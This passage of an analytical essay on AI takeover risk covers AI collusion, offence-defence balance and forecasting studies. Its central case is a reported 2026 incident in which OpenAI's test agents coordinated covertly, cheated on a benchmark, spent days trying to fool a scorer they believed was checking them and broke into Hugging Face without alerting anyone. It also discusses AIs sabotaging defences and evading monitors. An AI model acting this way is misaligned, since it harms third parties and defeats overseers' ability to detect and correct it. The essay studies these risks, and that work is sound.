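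People could make a conspiracy much harder to form by sending AIs fake invitations to join. In the example above, if half the invitations are tests, the chance that joining leads to success falls from 80% to 40%, even if no AI would ever report a genuine invitation. That is too low for the AI in the starting case to join. The tests have to be convincing, though, because an AI that learns to recognise them will behave well only during tests.

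The objection is weaker for tools that conceal information. Encryption can keep overseers from reading a message, and digital signatures can show that two messages came from the same sender, which makes it harder to impersonate an established member of the group. Neither helps people learn what the AIs want. AIs might also understand a tool that reveals information better than people do, and people would then be relying on an AI that may belong to the coalition.

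Copies of one model also need little verification. The objection is therefore strongest against an alliance of AIs from different companies with different goals, which would need the kind of proof that people could use too. For it to work, people would also have to use these tools routinely, before they had reason to suspect a plot.

### Collusion without a conspiracy

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can cause harm: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Most earlier surveys of AI risk focused on individual systems. One of its case studies of collusion is about software that sets prices at German petrol stations.

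Pricing software at competing fuel stations can keep prices high without a secret agreement. Each program only has to learn that when it cuts its price, the station across the road soon does the same and neither gains customers. The programs don't have to send each other messages or understand what a cartel is. This suggests that AIs might cooperate in ways that harm people with much less ability and intention than the word "conspiracy" implies.

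But petrol stations set prices repeatedly and see the results quickly, so their software can learn by trial and error. A takeover attempt offers few chances to practise, and the AI systems might not survive a failure. To cooperate, they would have to succeed within their first few attempts or rely on habits they learned in safer settings.

*Colosseum* (2026), a preprint on auditing collusion in groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate, cites related work on language models that divide markets between them. It also cites research on steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. If AI systems used steganography, overseers might read every word the systems sent each other and still miss the hidden message.

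### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents cooperated without permission in a test that was not designed to study collusion. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate, and a group of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

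Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. The benchmark's designers estimated that 30–40% of the programs could not be broken into that way, and agents that got stuck on impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right code for any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and fail them for getting the code by the wrong method. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the code.

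The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, and some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. They developed rules for pausing work and vetoing risky proposals. One agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset, asked the group for permission, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. The rules did not always work. Another agent gave the group about 40 seconds to object to a plan and went ahead when nobody answered, and agents sometimes overwrote each other's work.

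More surprisingly, some agents took risks for the others. To learn about the scorer, the group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that had already seen the code and so believed they had no chance of passing. These agents fit the last row of the join-or-report table, since they thought they had little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. So the agents cooperated mostly without bargaining, as the argument about copies would predict. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

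None of the agents tried to alert a person, and an automated search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One agent refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious, but didn't report it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been less than one in a thousand. So either each agent was extremely unlikely to report, or their choices were closely linked. But nobody had promised the agents a reward for reporting, and some noted that they had no obvious way to contact anyone. An easy reporting channel might have changed the result, and OpenAI could test that fairly cheaply.

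The incident can also be compared with the conditions in Drexler's argument.

| Condition | Makes collusion harder | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants needed | Many | No fixed number; about 700 attacked |
| Effect of one defector | Ruins the plan | A warning might have stopped it, but nobody gave one |
| Similarity | Different histories and objectives | About 95% came from one model, and many had the same problem |
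| Communication | Narrow channels | An open message board |
| Decisions | One each, without seeing the others act | Several days of watching and responding |
| Knowledge of the situation | Little | Agents pooled what they had learned |

The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because nearly every condition favoured the agents, but it does show how easily those conditions can arise unintentionally. OpenAI had replaced the system earlier agents had used to leave each other messages, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by the evening of 8 July.

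The objection about shared tools also holds up reasonably well. At first the agents trusted messages on a board where anyone could use any name, so a person with access could have joined in and given orders. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. But a signature only shows that the sender is the one who first claimed a name, so a person who claimed a name early enough could have signed messages too. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. People could also read the agents' reasoning afterwards. They could have used all of this against the group, but only if they had been watching at the time.

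The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents were coordinated. They noticed no case of it lying to them, but could not rule this out. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and depending on AI models in this way makes collusion between them hard to detect.

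### What the agents wanted

The incident is good evidence that copies of one model can find each other, divide up work and persuade one another to make sacrifices, but much weaker evidence about what AIs want in the long run. Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though they did not check the labels closely. Of these agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. Nearly all were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, and would have had no further use for Hugging Face after passing.

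Sixty-six of the 100 also showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details. This looks more like power-seeking, because such access is useful for many purposes. But an agent can seek this access to pass a test without caring about power for its own sake, and the agents had strong reasons to think it would help them cheat. They also put far more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people, whereas AIs with long-term plans to take over would mostly worry about people.

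That is only partly reassuring. The agents knew the attack was outside their assignment, and their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Not every member of a coalition needs to want to rule the world if most will help with whatever the group is doing. A few agents with more ambitious aims might then be able to direct many others, much as the most active coordinators did in July. But an agent willing to break into a company's servers to pass a test might still refuse to help overthrow a government. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances.

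It is also unclear why the agents were willing to help. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. If so, companies may be creating this willingness by accident while trying to make their products useful. They could perhaps also remove it by training agents to cooperate only with agents their users have approved. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Patel and Greenblatt debate at length whether this kind of cheating would lead to superintelligences that team up to take over the world.

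A better test of whether AI systems would form a broad coalition would bring together agents from several developers, give them different goals, and offer each an easy way to report the others, with a reward that would still matter to it after its task ended. If the agents still joined together, the case for a broad coalition would be much stronger. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that copies of one model, and perhaps closely related models from the same company, may cooperate by default when they share a problem and can communicate. How dangerous such a group would be depends on how much of the world's AI belongs to that model family and whether the AIs outside it would help people resist.

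## Whether defences can keep up

The last premise in the argument for the threshold is that defences do not keep up. This depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of preventing or surviving the attack. The idea comes from international relations and military strategy. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that analysts in those fields use it to assess how likely a conflict is. For example, if a thief needs £1,000 of equipment to open a £100 lock, householders can protect themselves cheaply, even against a rich thief. If a £10 tool opened every lock, householders would have to rely on the police or hope that nobody tried.

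AI changes how much effort both attack and defence take. If it makes picking locks and making them ten times easier, the balance between the two stays the same, however many times such improvements are repeated. The capability needed for a takeover might therefore keep rising as AI improves, so that AI never reaches it, as long as defenders use AI nearly as good as the attackers' and attacking isn't much easier than defending.

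Defenders may even gain as AI improves on both sides, if the weaknesses run out. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. The developer's AI finds and repairs 95 of them, but an attacker's slightly better AI can find those and three more, so the attacker has three ways in. Once the developer's AI can find and repair all 100, the attacker's AI has no flaws left to exploit, even if it is far more intelligent than the developer's.

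The resources needed for attack and defence vary so much between kinds of attack that it is misleading to speak of one balance for AI as a whole. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* calls the belief in such a balance a misconception. It therefore makes sense to look at each kind of attack separately.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and spends about three months building factories and solar panels around people. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, then the AI triggers them with a chemical spray and drones kill the few survivors.

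In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the AI 2027 scenario's pace of technological progress for the sake of argument. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that a world able to build the attacker's tools should also be able to build the defences. If the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings by then.

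Against airborne diseases, he suggests cleaner air, ultraviolet light, sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. His rough guess is that better air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold, and even a crude immune boost 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so a cut that large would bring the number to one or below and stop the disease from spreading. Constant sequencing of viruses in the environment would also make it hard for a new weapon to spread unnoticed.

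These figures assume that nearly everyone has the equipment. If better air protected only half of the places where people infect each other, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold. The total reduction would then be about sevenfold, and measles would still spread. An attacker could also start with a very large number of infections. If each case caused 0.9 new ones, the disease would eventually die out, but every person the attacker infected directly would lead to a total of about ten cases. Defenders would also have few chances to practise. Engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which they can't really do with a potentially catastrophic pathogen.

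Buterin claims that the AI would not win such a war cleanly, though he does not claim that people would either. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. But deterrence affects whether AIs would try, so an AI that held back for this reason might still be past the threshold. He admits that his measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but he doubts that drones could win suddenly and completely.

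He disagrees with many computer security professionals, who think that attackers will always find a way in. He expects defenders to win in the long run, for the reason given in the example of the 100 flaws. Before releasing code, developers could have AI search it for bugs, or prove mathematically that it has none of a certain kind. His evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he got this trend from an AI research tool, and it covers only code that people wrote using the best security techniques. It is weak evidence about the software that most organisations run.

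He concedes that flaws will persist where people can't state exactly what they want a program to do, and where companies prefer more features to better security. He thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive. This seems too optimistic about the near future, since hospitals and power stations often run old software that nobody wants to replace. His view is more plausible if there is enough AI labour to rewrite everything.

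Buterin argues that nobody should have to face a superhuman persuader alone. A loyal AI on each person's own device could warn them about manipulation, as a Taiwanese phone app already does for suspicious messages. He accepts that universal adoption would be very difficult within a few years, and would settle for protecting politicians, civil servants and some people in companies. The persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues give this idea some support, because an adviser that checked the persuading AI's many claims might have removed much of its advantage, though no participant in those studies had one.

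He says large-scale defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not control what people read so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that meeting these conditions could prevent a single knockout blow, but not that it would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if France's power grid could withstand any hacker, France would still have to beat a huge army of robots and drones from the two largest economies. In the discussion of the piece, the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the condition about local authorities is meant to prevent any one AI from controlling such an army, but he doubted that police AIs could compete with a national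 military. He suggested that governments could instead have different companies' AIs run different military units.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong because a takeover requires controlling people, not killing them all. Air filters and secure software make it harder to kill people, but they help much less against an AI that surrounds a city with drones and gives orders.

### Layers and doors

Barten and Martin (2025) ask in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* whether AIs that do what their owners intend could stop other AIs from taking over. They judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They think physical defence depends on the context, and are unsure about persuasion and economic competition. Their ratings deserve less weight than their arguments, because they call the ratings speculative and wrote part of the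 analysis with AI assistance.

Barten and Martin favour the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, which combines several imperfect defences so that each catches what the others miss. In their invented example, a logistics AI with a hidden goal passes all its safety tests and starts copying itself into neighbouring systems. Network monitors detect unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the AI's servers before it can do much.

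Under the "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain and winning there is enough for takeover. An attacker has to get through layers of defence one after another, but separate domains are like doors, any of which leads inside. Five independent layers that each stop 80% of attacks let through about 1 attack in 3,000, while an attacker who can try five independent doors that each stop 80% gets in about two times in three.

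The theorem is true by definition, so it can't show that such a domain exists. An AI that designed an unstoppable pathogen would have won in biology, but it would still need electricity, repairs and computers that people cannot switch off. Defenders who could reliably deny the AI any one of these would be safe. The armed forces are the most likely exception, because an AI that controlled them could use them to obtain the rest.

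In a 2022 essay on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AIs, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that such AIs have advantages over well-behaved ones, because they can steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also don't have to wait for humans with different beliefs and goals to agree on what to do. Well-behaved AIs may not even exist when people need them, since developers may build dangerous AIs before they know how to build safe ones.

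When a reader replied that people would be very hostile to an AI that lied and stole, Byrnes answered that they might not be able to recognise one. An AI that understood its situation would behave exactly like a trustworthy one until it had a chance to seize control. If people caught an early, clumsy attempt at deception, their attempts to correct the AI might only teach it to avoid getting caught.

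Byrnes also thinks it may already be possible for one unusually capable person to start a nuclear war by tricking or hacking early warning systems, or by bribing their operators. This is a difficult case for Buterin's argument, because the weapons already exist and cleaner air would not protect against them. Only the governments that own the weapons could make the warning systems harder to fool.

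### Permission to defend

AIs used for defence would have to obey the law, because their owners would be liable if they didn't. Barten and Martin consider what this would mean for different organisations. A security company can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options beyond them. Police can act only after someone breaks the law, and only in their own country. Armies and secret services can act abroad, but this may start a war. If an AI gained power entirely through legal persuasion and trade, police would have no grounds to stop it.

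The owner of a dangerous AI may also refuse to let anyone shut it down. Some owners would not believe their AI was a threat, and a few might want it to take over because they thought it would run the world better. Barten and Martin therefore conclude that AI could pose an existential threat even if researchers had solved alignment. However, defenders can openly use money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, while an attacker has to steal these or obtain them by deception.

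The law restricts raids more than protective measures. Nobody needs a warrant to repair their own software or put a filter in their own office. Buterin also wants defenders to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting attackers and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is available, but says that people sometimes have no choice but to pursue attackers and should decide case by case. Societies, for example, deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour.

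Defenders also have to persuade people to install the defences before an attack. In reply to those who expect defensive AI to stay ahead, Yudkowsky asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous. These examples suggest that societies respond slowly, even when the danger is obvious. But neither AI-induced psychosis nor pathogen research threatened governments' own power, and governments might move faster against something that did.

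Another participant in the discussion observed that an AI could plan around people's preparations, for example by making preparing for disaster seem ridiculous or by developing a virus that the most popular filters didn't stop. Buterin's calculation leaves this out because it treats the pathogen as fixed while the defences improve. An attacker who can study the defences before choosing a weapon has an advantage that doesn't depend on being more intelligent than the defenders.

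### If the defending AIs are disloyal

Buterin wants individuals to have AI that is explicitly loyal to them, and Barten and Martin assume that the defending AIs do what their owners intend. Kokotajlo replies that in the worse ending of AI 2027, nobody works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the leading companies' AIs absorb or crush their competitors. That leaves no independent second-strongest AI to install the lamps and filters.

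Buterin argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies could not produce secure code, people should doubt that superintelligence is so powerful. But the copies might be able to write secure code and choose not to. As the researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion, AIs would be supplying all the defensive technology, and could fail to produce whatever would stop them or produce a poor version of it.

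Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing suspicion, by running many impressive defence projects and neglecting only the ones that would work. The researcher Tom Davidson suggested that a company could catch them by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences, asking human experts for their own 50, and comparing the lists. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again.

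Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. OpenAI has not adopted every safeguard against concentrated power that experts could list today, he said, and hardly anyone would treat this as proof of bad intentions. Finnveden answered that pressure from a whole company would be much more effective than pressure from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he expected the company's leaders to trust their AI. Davidson's test also works only while human experts can still think of the important ideas themselves, so it would be most useful early, before AI is far ahead of them.

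How much a disloyal AI could do depends on the defence, and especially on whether people could check it without relying on another AI.

| Defence | What a disloyal AI could do | Could people check it themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and ultraviolet lamps | Develop a pathogen that they don't stop | Mostly, by testing the equipment |
| Constant sequencing of viruses | Leave one virus out of the alerts | Partly, by planting harmless samples |
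| Mathematical proofs about software | Prove the wrong thing, or exploit a bug in the proof-checker | Partly |
| Personal advisers | Mislead the people they advise | Hardly |
| AI-run drones, networks or police | Turn them against the people they protect | Perhaps not until it was too late |

One commenter argued that a superintelligence could defeat even mathematical checks by exploiting errors in the proof-checker or in people's understanding of what had been proved. Errors in the checker seem manageable, since programmers can write one small enough to inspect by hand and never let AI change it, but misunderstandings of what had been proved are harder to remove.

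If the AIs are loyal, the defences in the last row may be the best ones, because they can respond at the speed of an attack. If the AIs are disloyal, these defences make takeover easier, since people have already given the attackers an army and access to their networks, and spending more on them would make things worse. People who don't know whether the AIs are loyal have good reason to start with the filters and the proofs, even though these can't stop everything.

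Some AIs might also be loyal while others are not. The loyal ones could then expose the others, but people would need to know which were which. Finnveden thinks that once AIs pass some level of ability, people probably couldn't judge arguments between groups of AIs about which group was misaligned. Having some loyal AIs would also help less if most of the leading AIs had reasons to join together.

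### Simulated network attacks

Evidence about defence is easiest to collect in computer security, because AI can practise there without acting in the physical world. Even there, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found nine arguments in the literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Tests are more informative than these arguments, but most measure only attack or only defence.

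The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, tests AI on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The AI has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar software functions. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, and the AI has ordinary hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

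In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got halfway on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May and completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves an attack on an industrial control system.

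| Model | Date of report | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 steps on average | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. The longer trend is much clearer. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test single skills, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated 8 months.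 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that they had become too good for AISI's tests to measure well.

However, the simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders and none of the defensive software that real networks often have, and the AI was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, and says it cannot be sure the model could attack well-defended ones.

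Active defenders could make a large difference even if they rarely noticed any single step of an attack. If they had a 5% chance of noticing each step, a 32-step attack would finish undetected about one time in five. At 10%, that would fall to about one in thirty. These figures are only a rough guide because they treat the steps as independent, and noticing an intruder helps only if someone can respond in time. An attacker who had to avoid detection would also have to work more slowly and give up some of the easiest methods. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its future ranges.

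The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that some real defences are not enough, since AI agents broke into a working company without anyone asking them to. But one successful break-in is little evidence of how often such attacks fail, or of whether the much better defences around a bank or an army would hold.

The tests also hold the defences constant while the attackers improve. To learn whether defences can keep up, AISI would have to let the defenders use AI too. They would have good tools for finding flaws. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* reports that in August 2025, seven teams in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, used AI to find 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. That summer, the company XBOW also submitted over 1,000 vulnerabilities found by AI to a platform that pays for them. But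 finding a flaw helps whichever side acts first, and an attacker needs to use only one, while a defender has to write the repair and get every customer to install it.

### How far behind the defenders might be

The defence lag is the time between an AI ability first existing and defenders using AI of equal ability. Nobody measures it directly, but one rough indicator is how long open models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed models, which only their developers hold. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the difference between them may overstate how much the gap shrank.

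For a hospital that could afford only a free model, the open-model lag would be a reasonable guide to when it could *start* defending itself with AI as good as the attacker's. Many defenders could start sooner, because they can pay for closed models and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did for its partners with the newer Mythos Preview. Defenders may not have to depend on one company, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones by the following month.

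But once defenders have a model, they still need time to put it to use. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building a national cyber defence system powered by AI, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this may take five years. Replacing the ventilation in most of a country's buildings would probably take longer. In such cases, the time open models take to catch up with closed ones is a tiny part of the total delay in defence. Benchmarks can also overstate the abilities of open models, which may do well on familiar tests but less well on a long and unfamiliar attack. And although releasing an open model helps defenders catch up, it also gives a new tool to attackers who couldn't afford the closed model.

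Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how far trustworthy AIs could lag behind a misaligned superintelligence and still stop it. Kokotajlo fears that they would lose if they were six months behind, perhaps because the superintelligence would think of a strategy they had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead during an intelligence explosion, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because the superintelligence would still need years to build physical infrastructure and take over.

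They may be imagining different attacks. Six months matters little if the attacker has to build robot factories that everyone can see, but it could decide a contest over software, where an AI can use a new ability immediately. The open-model lag is least informative about software attacks because it is measured from a model's release. An AI that turned against its own developer could act months earlier, before defenders outside the company had seen it.

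## What forecasts and studies of disagreement show

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe combine the probabilities that someone will build superintelligence, that there will then be AIs that could take over, that those AIs would try, and that they would succeed if they tried. The overall figure is the product of these four probabilities, so readers can infer little from it about any one of them.

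Suppose Anna and Ben both see an 80% chance of superintelligence this century, and both think an attempt by AI capable of takeover would succeed half the time. Anna gives a 90% chance that such AI will exist once superintelligence does, and a 10% chance that it would try to take over. Ben's figures for the same two questions are 10% and 90%.

- Anna: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.6%
- Ben: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.6%

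In a survey that asked only for the total, Anna and Ben would appear to agree, though Anna is a threshold proponent and Ben is close to being a sceptic. If an experiment then convinced both of them that such AIs would certainly try, Anna's total would rise to 36% and Ben's only to 4%. Two proponents can also give totals that differ by a factor of 100, if one thinks that AIs have an 80% chance of trying and the other thinks 0.8%.

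### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters and two experts. In an earlier tournament, all eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. FRI published the results in March 2024.

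*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it worked together to find out what would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that will mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100.

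The two groups hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

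| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists by 2100 but people do not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
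| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy booming would not count. One concerned participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover during the project, which lowered their answer to FRI's main question. AI could also cause a catastrophe without taking over, for example if people used it to make a weapon.

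High forecasts are more informative than low ones about whether AI will reach the threshold. Someone who gives a 12% chance that AI will intentionally kill everyone by 2100 must give at least a 12% chance that it will be able to. But someone who gives 0.02% may think that AI will never be able to, or that it certainly will be able to but will have no reason to do it, so the sceptics' low forecasts are very weak evidence that they doubt AI will reach the threshold.

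### What explained the gap

The question most useful for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. For a typical pair whose forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would close only about 5% of that gap on average.

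If an evaluator did find these abilities, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This increase contributes little to the average because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Theoretical arguments generally didn't persuade them, but they were willing to change their forecasts in response to demonstrations, and this one would be about ability as much as motive. All these forecasts date from spring 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say after the incidents of 2026.

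Longer-term expectations seemed to matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four:

- how long AI will take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains
- how often AIs will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

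The last two bear on whether AIs could take over, though killing everyone is harder than taking over. The researchers found all four themes in the participants' forecasts and written arguments. They did not measure how much of the gap each theme explains, so one can't conclude that half of it comes from disagreement about ability.

### When AI would displace humans

In one question, FRI asked participants when, if ever, AI would become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. AIs that powerful could presumably take over if they wanted to, so a participant's answer is roughly the *latest* date by which that person expects AI to cross the threshold.

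Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which FRI takes to mean that they gave it less than a 50% chance of ever happening. The other eight apparently expected it eventually, although the median date was 2450. So most of FRI's sceptics look more like people who expect AI to need centuries to reach the threshold than like threshold sceptics. The forecasts of severe harms over the next thousand years show a similar pattern. The concerned group put most of the probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

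The long delay is still puzzling, because the sceptics also gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. Some argued that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, or that people might choose not to deploy such AI widely. FRI says the gap needs more research, including on when the sceptics expect superintelligence. If they expect it around 2400, they disagree with the concerned group mainly about when it will arrive. If they expect it around 2100, they must think that people can live alongside it for centuries without it gaining this much power, which is much closer to threshold scepticism.

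Some people may not reach their estimate by multiplying answers to separate questions. In one recorded call, a concerned participant, whom the report calls Wesley, tried to find out why a sceptic, "Blake", put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley wanted to know whether Blake expected AI far more capable than humans to be harmless, or expected it not to arrive this century. Blake did not rule out that such AI could be dangerous or that it could arrive this century. He also thought that current safeguards looked insufficient and that future ones would probably be haphazard. The moderator suggested that Blake's low figure came from a general belief that the world is too complicated for any particular bad story to come true. Blake thought this might be fair, but Wesley asked why nearly all the unforeseen outcomes should be good.

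That exchange should make survey designers cautious. If Blake had given four separate probabilities, their product might have been far above one in a thousand, and it is hard to know which answer he would have changed. The collaboration also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and nobody has shown that people can forecast technology well over such long periods. It is useful for learning how informed people reason, but not for estimating how many experts expect AI to reach the threshold.

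### Reasoning in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger group of people through existing interviews. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI's risks in nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises that supported them, including unstated premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. Two doctoral students checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

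Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions. They then looked for the root disagreements in each pair, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Claims about cause and effect made up about 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Claims about current facts and claims about values each made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises.

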